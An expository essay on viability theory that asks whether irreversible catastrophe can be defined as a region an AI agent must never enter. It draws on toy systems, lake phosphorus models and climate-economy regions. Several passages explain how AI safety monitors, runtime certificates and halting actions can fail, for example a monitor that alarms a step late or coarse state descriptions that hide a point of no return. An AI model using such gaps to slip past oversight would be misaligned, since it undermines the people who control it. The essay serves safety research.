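# Can irreversible catastrophe be defined as a region an AI agent must never enter?

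## States, choices and points of no return

Viability theory is the mathematics of keeping a changing system within given limits. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began it in 1976 as an attempt to turn the title of Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into equations. Chance stood for the many ways a system may develop, and necessity for the limits it must stay within. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) takes its epigraph from Democritus, who traced everything in the universe to chance and necessity. Fisheries scientists have since used the theory to set catches, and engineers have used it to keep model race cars on the track and to study how running robots avoid falling.

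AI agents are programs that act (run code, send messages, buy things) as well as answer questions. Some outcomes are so bad and so lasting that no agent should ever cause them. Listing and forbidding those outcomes is the simplest safeguard, but it isn't enough, because an agent can obey the rule until one of them has become unavoidable. Similarly, a car that takes a bend too fast is still on the road when it can no longer avoid crashing. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (Liniger and Lygeros, 2017) describes this problem in miniature cars. Liniger and Lygeros's earlier planner generated many short paths, discarded those that left the track and chose the one that made the most progress, but that path often ended where no further path stayed on the track. A rule for AI agents therefore has to forbid a larger region than the listed outcomes, and the question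 is which one.

A *state* is the model's full description of the system at one moment. The *controls* are the choices open to whoever steers the system. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and a choice into the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), where x is the state, u is the choice and t is the time step. Somebody also has to judge which states are acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine this. Those states make up the *desired set*, K, and all others make up the *failure set*. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara, 2017), a study of dengue in Cali, Colombia, bases K on the city health office's limit on the number of infected people.

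In a study like that, the modellers fix all of these things before they start. The hard case is an *open-ended agent*, one whose builders do not fix its tasks, tools and possible actions beforehand. It helps to begin with a system in which everything is known.

### Six states

The system below has few enough moves to check by hand.

| State | Possible next states | In K? |
|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | yes |
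| B | A or C | yes |
| C | D or E | yes |
| D | F | yes |
| E | B | no |
| F | F | no |

So K = {A, B, C, D} and the failure set is {E, F}. An agent in E returns to B at the next step, so E stands for damage that someone can repair. An agent that enters F can never leave it.

An agent in C that is forbidden to enter the failure set cannot move to E, so it moves to D, which is allowed. The only move from D leads to F. By obeying the rule in C, the agent avoids E, a failure it could have repaired, but ends up in F, which is irreparable.

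Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Safe Value Functions* that a controller that only avoids the failure set at each step may reach a state where the constraint has become impossible to satisfy. How often this happens depends on the system and cannot be determined from the failure set alone. In *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, Heim and Spröwitz (2018) looked for such states in a simple model of running, a body bouncing on a springy leg. The state is the share of the body's energy due to its height at the top of each hop, the choice is the angle at which the leg lands, and failure means hitting the ground or reversing direction. On a grid of 800 by 800 combinations of state and choice, almost every combination that avoided immediate failure also left it possible to avoid failure forever, with exceptions only in unusual corner cases. In the six-state system, by contrast, failure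 is already unavoidable from half of the states in K.

### The kernel, the basin and what lies outside both

The central object of the theory is the *viability kernel*: the states in K from which some sequence of choices keeps the system in K forever. A companion notion, the *capture basin* of a target C, collects the states from which some sequence of choices reaches C in finite time. In symbols:

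Viab(K) = {x in K : some sequence of choices keeps x(t) in K for every t ≥ 0}

Capt(C) = {x : some sequence of choices brings x(t) into C at some finite t}

*The Method of Characteristics Revisited A Viability Approach* (Aubin, 1999) bases both on a theorem Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 for systems that move continuously. Roughly, a closed region can hold a system forever if, at every point on its edge, the system's velocity points inward or along the edge. Aubin's kernel is the largest part of K with this property.

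When time runs in steps, the matching condition is that every state in the region has at least one move that stays in the region. Patrick Saint-Pierre turned this idea into a practical algorithm for computing the kernel. It deletes every state that has no safe successor, then checks the remaining states again, because a deletion may have removed another state's only safe successor. In symbols, K₀ = K, and Kₙ₊₁ contains the states of Kₙ that have at least one move into Kₙ.

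In the six-state example, the first pass deletes D because its only move leads to F. C survives that pass because it can move to D, but once D is deleted, C can move only to E, so the second pass deletes C. The third pass deletes nothing, since A can stay where it is and B can move to A. The kernel is therefore {A, B}. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, uses a finite version of the same procedure and notes that it must stop within as many passes as there are states.

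As *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains for fisheries models, the set that remains after k passes contains the states that can stay acceptable for k more steps. C survives the first pass but not the second, so a planner has to look at least two steps ahead to reject it.

An agent in C must leave K, but it can still return to the kernel by going through E to B. To distinguish C from D, we need the capture basin of the kernel, which is the set of states from which some route leads into {A, B}. Here it is {A, B, C, E}. The remaining states, D and F, form the *irrecoverable set*, from which no sequence of choices leads back to the kernel. The *point of no return* is the step at which the system enters this set. Here it is the move from C to D, which takes place entirely inside K, so a monitor that checks only whether the present state is acceptable would raise its alarm one step late.

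Irrecoverable is narrower than irreversible. If A had no move to B, entering A would be irreversible but harmless, because A is in the kernel. Many actions permanently close off options without closing off the acceptable ones, and a definition that counted them all as catastrophes would be useless.

### Which region to forbid

There are at least four candidates for the region an agent must never enter.

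| Forbidden region | In the example | Can the agent always comply? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure set | E, F | No: D has only a forbidden move | Can drive the agent from C into D |
| Everything outside the kernel | C, D, E, F | Yes, from A and B | Gives no guidance once the agent is in C |
| The irrecoverable set | D, F | Yes, from A, B, C and E | Allows any number of repairable failures |
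| Every state from which F is reachable | all six | No state remains | Forbids everything |

A state belongs to the irrecoverable set only if *every* sequence of choices from it fails to bring the system back. Reachability, perhaps the most natural reading of "dangerous", requires only *one* sequence that ends in disaster. By that test the whole system is dangerous, because F can be reached even from A, by way of B, C and D.

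Forbidding everything outside the kernel is the cautious choice, and an agent inside the kernel can always comply because the kernel was built that way. The rule is weak when something pushes the agent into C anyway. Both moves from C break the rule, and it treats them as equally bad, although one leads to repair and the other to F.

The irrecoverable set handles C correctly, and an agent outside the set can always stay outside it, because if a route leads from a state to the kernel, every state along that route also has a route to the kernel. But an irreversible catastrophe must be both irreversible and catastrophic, and the set mainly captures the first condition. It doesn't measure how bad the recoverable states are. An agent could cycle from B to C to E and back to B forever, failing every third step, without ever entering the set. E might be a website going down for a minute or a famine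 from which the population eventually recovers.

It also counts as irrecoverable some states from which the system would keep returning to K. For example, two further states, X in K and Y outside it, might have no moves except from X to Y and from Y to X. The system would be acceptable half the time, forever. But it could never stay in K, so neither state belongs to the kernel or leads to it, and both count as irrecoverable. Whether this alternation is a catastrophe depends on what Y is like.

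This suggests that one forbidden region is not enough. In the example, a sensible rule would be to stay in {A, B} normally, to go from C to E if something has gone wrong, and never to enter D. This rule requires two boundaries and an order of priority between them.

Whether E belongs to the viability kernel depends on how the kernel is defined. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, let an agent continue after a failure and define the kernel as the states where it can avoid failure from the next step onward. E is one of these states. Two engineers could therefore both promise to keep an agent "in the viability kernel" and disagree about whether E is allowed.

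### Penalties in place of prohibitions

Builders of learning agents often penalise failure instead of prohibiting it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, they commonly subtract a large penalty when the agent fails and hope that it is large enough. Massiani, Heim and colleagues proved that, for systems without randomness and with bounded rewards, there is always a finite threshold above which any penalty is large enough. The best behaviour for the penalised task is then also the best among those that never fail.

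In the six-state example, the penalty needed to keep the agent out of C grows with the gap between the fatal choice and the visible failure. Suppose the move from B to C earns 10, every other move earns nothing, and each step of delay multiplies a reward or penalty by 0.9. An agent that takes the 10 can delay failure until the third step by going through D. The penalty is then multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73, so it must exceed 10/0.73, roughly 13.7, before the agent avoids C. With a gap of 50 steps, it would have to exceed about 1,900.

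For an agent already in C, the effect of a penalty for failure depends on whether failure ends the run. *Safe Value Functions*, by Massiani and colleagues, treats failure as the end of the run, so the agent is penalized only once. It therefore does better to go to D and be penalized a step later than to go to E and be penalized now, which is the same perverse choice that the simple prohibition produced. If the run continues and the agent is penalized for every step it spends in failure, E brings one penalty and F brings an endless series of them, so E is the better choice whenever the discount factor is above one half. Neither scheme requires computing a kernel, but above that threshold they lead to opposite choices in C, the one state where the difference between repairable and final failure matters.

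### The boundary depends on who can do what

If the system gains one move, from D to B, the deletion algorithm removes nothing, because A can stay in A, B can go to A, C can go to D and D can go to B. The kernel grows from {A, B} to all of K, and the irrecoverable set shrinks from {D, F} to {F}. D itself is the same as before, but there is now a way to get from it to B.

Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, attach the set of controls to the kernel as a subscript, so that the same K has one kernel for one set of policies and another for a larger set. This notation is worth copying because whether a state is recoverable can depend on who holds the controls. Suppose that only a human operator can make the move from D to B, perhaps because it requires a backup that the agent cannot access.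 Then D is irrecoverable for the agent alone but recoverable for the agent and the operator together. A description of a state as "beyond recovery" is therefore incomplete without specifying whose actions are taken into account.

For AI agents, this dependence is a problem because adding a control can enlarge the kernel but never shrink it. The definition requires only that some good sequence of choices exists. If the agent gains a direct move from A to F, a button that ruins everything at once, the kernel is still {A, B}. The system is as safe as before by this definition, but in practice it is safe only if the agent never presses the button.

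Aubin calls a region *viable* if at least one course from each point stays inside it, and *invariant* if every course does. In the original six-state system, no part of K is invariant, because a careless agent can reach F from any state. Viability therefore shows only that a competent and willing controller could stay inside the region, not that an agent whose motives or skill are in doubt would do so.

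Turning the kernel into a restriction on moves can close the gap. Heim and Spröwitz delete state-action pairs as well as states. In the six-state system, this leaves both moves open in A but only the return to A open in B, and any agent restricted to those moves stays in K whatever its goal. They also found that two leg designs with identical kernels can leave very different numbers of safe moves. The design with more safe moves is easier to control and tolerates more mistakes.

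### When moves can miscarry

So far every move has led where the agent intended. Now suppose that the moves are the same as at the start, but each move from A or B has a one-in-a-thousand chance of landing in D instead. Tsiokos counts a move as safe only if every state it has a nonzero chance of reaching is safe. By that standard, the first pass removes D and the second removes A, B and C, which leaves the kernel empty. Even an agent that always chooses to stay in A, the best option available, fails the test.

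The *guaranteed viability kernel* contains only the states from which some strategy keeps the system safe against every possible disturbance. The disturbance may also be a rival with choices of its own, which is a harder case. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara, who call this kernel robust, asked from which levels of infection Cali could keep dengue under a set ceiling for 60 days, with a limited capacity to kill mosquitoes by spraying. They computed the kernel with fixed infection rates, then with rates that varied from day to day within a medium range or a wide one. Widening the range can only remove states from the kernel, since a strategy must work in more scenarios, and they found the kernel highly sensitive to that variation. The guarantee therefore depends partly on how many disturbances the modeller has thought of, and it becomes harder to meet as that list grows, until perhaps no state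 qualifies.

When the kernel is empty, one can still ask which starting point keeps the system in the set longest. Aubin calls a set with an empty kernel a repeller. He shows that, for systems that follow an ordinary differential equation, there is a maximum time the system can stay in a closed and bounded repeller, and that at least one starting point achieves it.

More often, people lower the demand. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define the *stochastic viability kernel* as the set of states from which some strategy keeps the system in K, over a stated time, with at least a stated probability β:

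Viab_β = {x : some strategy gives P(x(t) in K for t = 0, …, T) ≥ β}

A strategy here is a rule that picks a choice for each state and time, so the agent can react to what has happened. The computation runs backward from the last step, T, where a state scores 1 if it is in K and 0 if it is not. At each earlier step, a state outside K scores 0. For a state in K, each choice leads to an average next-step score over the possible disturbances, and the state's score is the highest of these averages. The states that score at least β form the kernel.

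With the one-in-a-thousand slip, an agent that stays in A has about a 90 percent chance of getting through 100 steps and about a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000. So A is in the 90 percent kernel for 100 steps but not for 1,000.

Doyen and De Lara give a toy example in which the trouble is less obvious. A marker sits at −1, 0 or 1 and must stay within that range. At each step the agent must move it one place left or right, and there is a 1 percent chance of a push one place further left and a 1 percent chance of a push one place further right. From either edge the agent can move the marker inward to 0, where a push cannot take it out of range. From 0 both moves lead to an edge, and a push in the same direction sends the marker out. The marker is at 0 about every second step, so over 40 steps it faces a 1 percent risk about 20 times, and the best strategy keeps it in range with a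 probability of about 82 percent. (The paper gives a lower figure because two coefficients in its matrix are swapped.) Over 20 steps the probability is about 90 percent.

A 90 percent chance of survival is therefore achievable from all three positions over 20 steps, but from none over 40. Over unlimited time the probability of survival falls to zero, so the kernel is empty for every β above zero. When each step carries some small, irreducible risk, a rule that an agent must "never" enter a region has to be replaced by a limit on the probability of entering it over a set period, and someone has to choose both the limit and the period.

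### From six states to an agent with tools

Six states fit in a table, but for a system with continuous quantities, such as speed or infection rates, the standard methods lay a grid over the states and run the deletion algorithm on the grid points. Sepulveda Salcedo and De Lara divided each of their two state variables into 70 parts, giving 4,900 cells. Six variables at the same resolution would give more than 100 billion. Heim and Spröwitz estimate that the more efficient methods, which work only for particular classes of systems, can handle up to six to ten state variables.

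Grids also introduce errors, and it matters whether these make the kernel too large or too small. According to Kittel and colleagues, Saint-Pierre's method approaches the kernel from outside, so on a coarse grid it generally includes some states that do not belong. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) reports that existing grid methods in general may label unsafe states safe at any finite resolution. Liniger and Lygeros dealt with this by always assuming the worst possible rounding error. Their cars then drove more safely and slightly more slowly. Keeping the planner inside the kernel also made planning about ten times faster in early tests, since there were far fewer paths to consider. Both the added safety and the faster planning depend on a good model of the car.

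An open-ended agent has no grid of states. Its state is most naturally the whole record of its work so far, including every instruction, action and reply. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) explains that a language model by itself is a finite object, but one with an external memory and the means to run code can carry out any computation that a computer can. Questions about its future behaviour are therefore subject to the same limits as questions about programs in general, and no procedure can decide for every such agent whether it is safe. A proof may still be possible for a particular agent or a restricted one, but no deletion algorithm can work for all of them.

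*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing the record with a short list of yes-or-no facts chosen for the application, such as whether the agent may write files, whether it is inside a protected directory and whether an irreversible call has gone through. Twenty such facts give at most about a million states, which a computer can handle easily. Tool calls fall into a finite number of types, and an agent that enters an unsafe state cannot leave it.

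All of this depends on an assumption the paper states openly, that the listed facts and the present action determine the probabilities for the next step and nothing else in the record affects them. The six states show what happens when that is false. Suppose the listed facts don't distinguish C from D, so both appear as one state, M. Since C can move to D, M appears to have a move to itself, and M is in K. The deletion algorithm therefore keeps M and reports a kernel of {A, B, M}, which is all of K, including the state from which F is certain. The algorithm runs correctly, but its answer is wrong because merging C and D removed the point of no return from the description.

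The same scheme includes an action that halts the agent, hands control to a human and is assumed to end the run safely. If halting is always safe, every state that is not already a failure is in the kernel. But halting is not always safe in a system with a state like D, because D leads to F whether or not the agent acts again. A half-finished data transfer might be such a state.

### What a definition has to state

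To define irreversible catastrophe as a region, one has to write down:

- the states, and so which situations count as different;
- the dynamics, including the ways in which a move can miscarry;
- the controls, and who holds them;
- the desired set K;
- the time span;
- the accepted probability of staying within bounds.

Of these, K looks most like a matter of taste. Changing it can leave the irrecoverable set as it was or expand it to every state. If the six states keep their original moves and E is accepted as a tolerable nuisance, K becomes {A, B, C, D, E}. The kernel grows to {A, B, C, E}, and the irrecoverable set stays {D, F}. People who disagree about how bad E is can therefore still agree on where the point of no return lies. But if E is left out again and A is removed too, the agent can no longer retreat from B to A without leaving K. The procedure then deletes D, C and B in turn,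 which empties the kernel. All six states now count as irrecoverable, including A, where the agent could have stayed forever. A standard set slightly too high makes the definition worthless rather than stricter, because it no longer distinguishes A from F.

The builders of an open-ended agent can settle K, the time span and the probability before they release it, but not the states, the dynamics and the controls. These change whenever the agent gains a new tool, account or party to deal with, changing the boundary of the irrecoverable set.

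## A polluted lake whose tipping point moves

Ecologists call a clear lake with few nutrients *oligotrophic* and a murky lake full of algae *eutrophic*. A lake can go from clear to murky quite suddenly, usually because of phosphorus. Farms buy phosphorus in fertiliser and animal feed, and rain and melting snow wash some of it into the lake, where it makes algae grow.

Carpenter and Cottingham (1997), in *Resilience and Restoration of Lakes*, explain how the change sustains itself. While a lake grows little algae, its deep water keeps its oxygen through the summer, which helps hold phosphorus in the sediment. When algae multiply, the oxygen can run out, and the sediment then releases phosphorus that feeds more algae. Cutting the phosphorus inflow to its old level may not clear the lake, because the sediment now supplies phosphorus too. The inflow may have to fall much further. This dependence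 on the past is called *hysteresis*.

The standard model has two variables, the phosphorus in the water (P) and the inflow from farms (L):

dP/dt = −bP + L + r·P^q / (m^q + P^q)

dL/dt = u

The term −bP is the phosphorus the lake loses, for example through its outlet. The last term in the first line is recycling from the sediment. It is close to zero in clean water, rises steeply around P = m and levels off at r. The manager's choice, u, is how fast to raise or lower the inflow. Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, takes r = 1, m = 1 and q = 8 from earlier work and compares three values of b. Solving the equation for the levels at which P can rest gives these thresholds:

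| Type of lake | b | Turns murky when inflow exceeds | Clears when inflow falls below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible | 0.4 | 0.23 | never |
| Hysteretic | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Reversible | 2 | no jump for inflows up to 1 | no jump for inflows up to 1 |

In the hysteretic lake, P jumps from about 0.74 to about 1.9 as the inflow creeps past 0.51.

Most real lakes recover. *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* describes a review of 35 cases in which most lakes settled into a new steady state 10 to 15 years after the inflow fell, delayed mainly by phosphorus from the sediment. Sondergaard, Jensen and Jeppesen (2001), in *Retention and Internal Loading of Phosphorus in Shallow, Eutrophic Lakes*, report delays of up to decades where the sediment holds a lot of phosphorus. Researchers also dispute whether shallow lakes have two stable states at all. *Bimodality and alternative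 equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns* reports that, over three to five years, the amount of algae rises linearly with the amount of nutrients, apparently over the whole range. In the early years, it is hard to tell a slow recovery from a second stable state. The model is therefore useful for testing definitions, but not for forecasting what a particular lake will do.

### What restoration costs

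Martin's desired set K requires clear water and profitable farming. In her main calculations, the water counts as clear when P is at most 0.5. Farming is profitable only if the inflow is at least 0.1, and the inflow may not exceed 1. Laws and farming habits take time to change, so the manager can move the inflow by at most 0.1 per unit of time, and a cut from 1 to 0.1 takes nine units. She looks 50 units ahead.

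In the hysteretic lake, the edge of the viability kernel is the path on which the manager cuts the inflow as fast as possible and P just reaches 0.5 before it falls. On this path, cutting at full speed is the only choice that keeps the lake in K, and beyond it no choice does. Tracing the path backward shows that no lake with an inflow above about 0.62 is in the kernel, even if its water contains no phosphorus. The kernel can also be empty. In the irreversible lake, P settles at 0.25 when the inflow is at the farmers' minimum, so if the limit on P were below 0.25, the manager could not keep the lake clear and the farms profitable for long.

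For states outside the kernel, Martin calculates the cost of getting back. Her simplest measure is the time the lake spends murky, on the condition that farms never lose money. States in the kernel cost nothing, and if the lake is not back in K after 50 units, the cost is infinite. Resilience is the inverse of this cost:

resilience = 1 / (lowest cost of restoration after the worst disturbance expected)

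For example, suppose the hysteretic lake rests at an inflow of 0.2 and P = 0.25. A sudden addition of 0.15 leaves it in the kernel, so the cost is zero and the resilience is infinite. An addition of 0.35 leaves it murky for about 0.4 time units, which gives a resilience of about 2.5. Martin's cost leaves out what the manager spends on enforcing the cuts, so a policy with a cost of zero isn't necessarily free.

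### A line or a price?

A lake with an inflow of 0.9 and P = 0.4 has clear water and profitable farms, so its state is in K. But P is rising and will pass 0.5 within about a fifth of a time unit in the hysteretic lake, and sooner in the irreversible one. If the manager cuts the inflow at full speed, the hysteretic lake peaks at about P = 1.8 and is clear again after roughly 16 time units, but the irreversible lake never clears. The same starting state is therefore like C in the six-state system if b is 0.8, and like D if b is 0.4.

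The irreversible lake has a definite line at a P of about 0.87. With the inflow held at 0.1, P falls back to 0.25 if it starts below the line and climbs to about 2.75 if it starts above. Recovery time grows without limit as the starting level approaches the line from below. Martin's deadline therefore moves the line slightly, because a lake that would have cleared in the 51st unit of time counts as lost.

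The line also depends on what people are willing to give up. Martin's second cost function lets farms lose money for a while and adds the weighted loss to the weighted time the lake spends murky. The best policy is then to cut the inflow below 0.1 until the lake clears and raise it again afterwards. This helps only a little in the irreversible lake, where even stopping the inflow entirely moves the line only from 0.87 to 0.94. To clear the lake from its murky resting level, someone would have to remove about 0.38 more phosphorus per unit of time than enters. The model doesn't include that option, so the cost is infinite, but a town with dredgers might face a very large finite bill.

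Raising the minimum inflow that farmers need has the opposite effect. The hysteretic lake clears only below an inflow of 0.14, so if farms needed 0.15 to break even, it would be irreversible too. Mathias, Rougé and Deffuant (2013), in *Lake eutrophication and environmental change*, set the minimum at 0.4 for a lake with b = 5/6. With the usual exponent of 8 and no random variation, that lake clears only below about 0.19, so it can never clear while farms break even. Mathias and colleagues define *adaptive capacity* as the reduction in expected harm, or in a similar measure, that new policy options bring. This usefully measures how much "irreversible" depends on the options considered.

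This model describes irreversibility with both a boundary and a cost function. The boundary moves if the controls, the deadline or the minimum demands change. The cost rises toward the boundary and becomes infinite there. The cost function therefore adds information that the irrecoverable set lacks, because it ranks the states from which recovery is possible. It can't rank the irrecoverable states, so a lake that is unpleasant to swim in and a lake that poisons a town both have infinite cost if neither can recover.

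### Recovery as a probability

Weather makes the inflow vary from year to year. Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant (2013) added this variation to Martin's model in *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics*, which is also a chapter of Rougé's thesis, *Resilience and vulnerability in the framework of viability theory* (2013). They rescaled the variables, so their numbers don't match Martin's. In each step, the manager can change the mean inflow by at most 0.05, and the actual inflow differs from that mean by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. In one simulation, a lake that started at a stable clear level turned murky within 15 steps, although the mean inflow never changed.

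Returning to clear water is therefore not enough, because the next wet year may undo it. The target is a stochastic viability kernel, the set of states from which the lake can be kept clear for 1,000 steps with at least 99 percent probability. Resilience is the highest achievable probability of reaching this kernel within 30 steps.

In the hysteretic lake, Rougé and colleagues found that the best policy brings the lake back within 30 steps from every state they considered, with a probability of practically 1. From some states just outside the kernel, the lake either returns within a few steps or turns murky and returns much later, with a gap of five or six steps in which almost no returns occur. An average return time can fall in this gap and match neither outcome. In the irreversible lake, the probability of return can lie between 0 and 1, so the boundary is a band rather than a line, and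 defining a forbidden region requires choosing a cutoff within that band.

They also tested a manager who starts cutting only when the lake turns murky. Under this policy, some clear lakes have a small chance of turning murky at each step, and the manager does nothing to reduce it. Cutting at full speed from the start was the best policy in every case, partly because the model only requires a minimum farm income, so cutting early carries no penalty.

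### When the boundary moves

So far b and r have been constants. In a real lake, phosphorus builds up in the sediment during the years of heavy inflow, and more stored phosphorus probably means more recycling. Suppose that it raises r in the hysteretic lake:

| r | Turns murky when inflow exceeds | Clears when inflow falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| 1.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 1.20 | 0.50 | never |

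As r rises, the level at which the lake turns murky barely moves, but the level at which it clears falls, reaching the farmers' minimum after a rise of only about 5 percent. If r rises further, a lake that has settled into its murky state can't recover while farming pays.

One remedy is to make the stored phosphorus a third state variable, with its own equation for how it builds up and drains away. The state then consists of the phosphorus in the water, the inflow and the phosphorus in the sediment. The boundary that seemed to move in two dimensions is a fixed surface in three, and the lake's state moves relative to it. Chapel, Martin and Deffuant computed resilience this way in *Lake eutrophication: Using resilience evaluation to compute sustainable policies*. They found that including the sediment is crucial in some regions of the state space, which implies that the two-variable model is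 adequate elsewhere.

Redrawing the two-dimensional map every year is no substitute for adding r as a third variable. On today's map, with r fixed at 1, the earlier lake with an inflow of 0.9 and P = 0.4 recovers after about 16 time units. But the manager needs eight units to bring the inflow down to 0.1. If r rises by 0.01 per unit, it reaches 1.08 by then, and the lake clears only if the inflow is below about 0.075. The lake is therefore already irrecoverable at the start, although that day's map puts it on the safe side of the line.

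Adding a variable works if somebody knows how it changes, can measure it and has enough computing power for the larger computation. Chapel and colleagues kept the computation manageable by approximating the boundary with support vector machines, a method that learns to classify points.

Measuring r is the harder problem. In a clear lake with b = 0.8 and an inflow of 0.3, raising r from 1 to 1.05 changes P by about 0.00002, too little for any monitoring programme to detect. Years of data from the clear lake therefore contain almost no information about r, which determines whether the lake could recover. Sampling the mud helps, but the 2026 study *Phosphorus storage and release dynamics in an oxbow lake* still describes accounting for stored phosphorus as a significant challenge in restoring lakes. Without sediment measurements, recoverable and unrecoverable lakes appear as the same state,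 just as C and D did when a coarser description merged them.

Martin suggests setting upper and lower bounds on an unknown parameter and treating it as a disturbance, which leads to a guaranteed viability kernel. If r may be anywhere between 1 and 1.2, the manager has to treat a lake settled in its murky state as lost, even though it may not be. Like any guaranteed kernel, this one covers only the possibilities the modeller has thought of.

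Sometimes the desired set itself changes, for example if farmers expect their income to rise every year. The kernel then depends on the starting date:

Viab(t₀) = {x in K(t₀) : some sequence of choices keeps x(t) in K(t) for every t ≥ t₀}

Here the extra variable is time. The kernel is a fixed region in the space of states and dates, and the kernel for a given date is a slice through that region. Martin left the harder cases aside. Doyen and De Lara's backward computation can handle them over a finite period, and Rougé writes out the computation with a different acceptable set for each step. But someone has to know the schedule of changes in advance. For unlimited time, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, describe a method that compresses all of time into a bounded variable. The method works only if outside conditions eventually settle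 down, and they doubt that it suits ecosystems under steadily rising temperatures.

### Failing because conditions change too fast

In the simple lake model with constant r, a lake resting in its clear state stays clear as long as the manager keeps the inflow below 0.51, however fast the inflow rises. Other systems can collapse without crossing any such threshold if conditions change too quickly. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, called this *rate-dependent tipping* and demonstrated it in a simple climate model. It is now usually called rate-induced tipping.

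O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems*, studied how an ecosystem can collapse when conditions change too quickly, using a model of plants and the animals that eat them, such as rabbits. Rabbits do well when plants grow faster, as long as the plants stay small. They avoid overgrown bushes, where predators may hide, and can't graze on plants that have grown too tall. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the rabbits multiply and keep the plants short. If it rises quickly, the plants outgrow them, the rabbits eat less and die out, and the plants grow taller still. Every fixed growth rate along the way has a stable state in which both survive, but that state shifts as the growth rate rises, and the rabbit population can't keep up if it shifts too quickly.

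Their test for this danger needs only the maps for fixed conditions. They check whether the old resting state, placed on the new map, would still lead to the new resting state. If it wouldn't, a fast enough change will cause a collapse. For one series of changes, they found that collapse required a large enough total rise in the plants' growth rate and a peak speed of increase above about 0.045 per day per day. Such a threshold applies to a system that starts at rest. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) points out that ecosystems are constantly disturbed and often aren't at rest, and that even a slow change can lead to collapse from some starting states.

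A system can also recover after crossing a threshold. Suppose the hysteretic lake is resting at an inflow of 0.5 and the inflow jumps to 0.6. If the inflow drops back to 0.5 within a little more than one time unit, the lake returns to its clear state, because P has not yet risen far enough to keep climbing. Hastings and colleagues describe the general effect, in which a system can survive a brief overshoot if conditions reverse quickly compared with its own pace. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek use "points of no return" for combinations of the size and speed of a change at which reversing it no longer prevents the collapse. In a more abstract model, they also found cases in which the reversal itself causes the collapse.

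A limit on the inflow, or on any other outside condition, is therefore a poor way to define the region to avoid. It can permit a change that is fatal because it happens too fast, and it can forbid a brief crossing that does no lasting harm. A region that covers both the system and its conditions can avoid these errors. For the rabbits, this region has three variables (plants, rabbits and the plants' growth rate) and is computed for every change in the growth rate up to a stated speed. If conditions may change at any speed, the guaranteed kernel shrinks to the states from which the system could survive a sudden jump to any growth rate in the range.

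## A climate and economy model with several danger regions

A viability kernel contains every state from which a manager could keep a system acceptable, whether the manager has to act once or forever. In *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016) separate these cases. They distinguish the *default*, what a system does when nobody intervenes, from *management*, what people can make it do instead. They picture humanity in a boat on a river, where floating is the default and rowing is management. In the fastest stretches, nobody can row upstream.

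The names of the regions come from this picture, so a "lake" in this section is a region on a map of states and has nothing to do with phosphorus.

Kittel, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, express the regions in terms of kernels and capture basins, so that a computer can find them. Viab₀(K) is the kernel when only the default is available, and Viab(K), the *manageable region*, is the kernel when every policy is available. Capt(C) is the capture basin of C, and Capt_K(C) includes only the states that can reach C by a route that stays in K on the way. A minus sign removes the second set's states from the first, and ∩ keeps the states that two sets share.

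| Region | What is possible from there | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Stay in K forever without management | Viab₀(K) |
| Glade | Reach a shelter without leaving K | Capt_K(Shelter) − Shelter |
| Lake | Stay in K forever by managing, or reach a shelter by leaving K for a while | Viab(K) ∩ Capt(Shelter) − Shelter − Glade |
| Backwater | Stay in K forever by managing, but never reach a shelter | Viab(K) − Capt(Shelter) |
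| Eddy | Return to K again and again, but never stay | The largest pair of sets, one in K and one outside, that lie in each other's capture basins and outside Capt(Viab(K)) |
| Abyss | Be in K a limited number of times, then never again | All remaining states |
| Trench | Never reach K again | All states − Capt(K) |

The first four regions make up the manageable region. Some states outside it still have a route back, as C and E do in the six-state system, and the full scheme has names for them too. The last three regions make up the irrecoverable set. In the six-state system, F is a trench, D is an abyss, and X and Y, which alternate forever, form an eddy.

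Most of the new information concerns the recoverable regions, which differ in how much they depend on somebody's continued effort. If an AI agent manages the system, the shelter is the set of states in which people could switch the agent off and the system would stay acceptable.

### The lake dilemma

Heitzig and colleagues illustrate the lake with two plants competing for a field. Each plant improves the soil for itself and spoils it for the other. The desired set requires the plants to cover more than 0.65 of the field. Under normal harvesting, the less productive plant settles at a cover of about 0.52, below the threshold. A quota that halves the harvest raises its cover to about 0.79, which the more productive plant reaches without a quota.

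A farmer whose field is full of the less productive plant can keep the quota forever, or protect the other plant and harvest the present one harder until the field changes over. During the changeover, the soil suits neither plant for some time, and the cover falls below 0.65. The farmer faces the *lake dilemma*, a choice between staying in an acceptable state that depends on management forever and passing through an unacceptable period to reach lasting safety.

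A rule never to leave K forbids the changeover, so the farmer has to keep the quota, however likely it is to fail one day. Adding probabilities to the rule doesn't help. The changeover is certain to leave K once, so its probability of never leaving K is zero. The quota would therefore rank higher under a stochastic viability kernel even if it had only one chance in a thousand of lasting.

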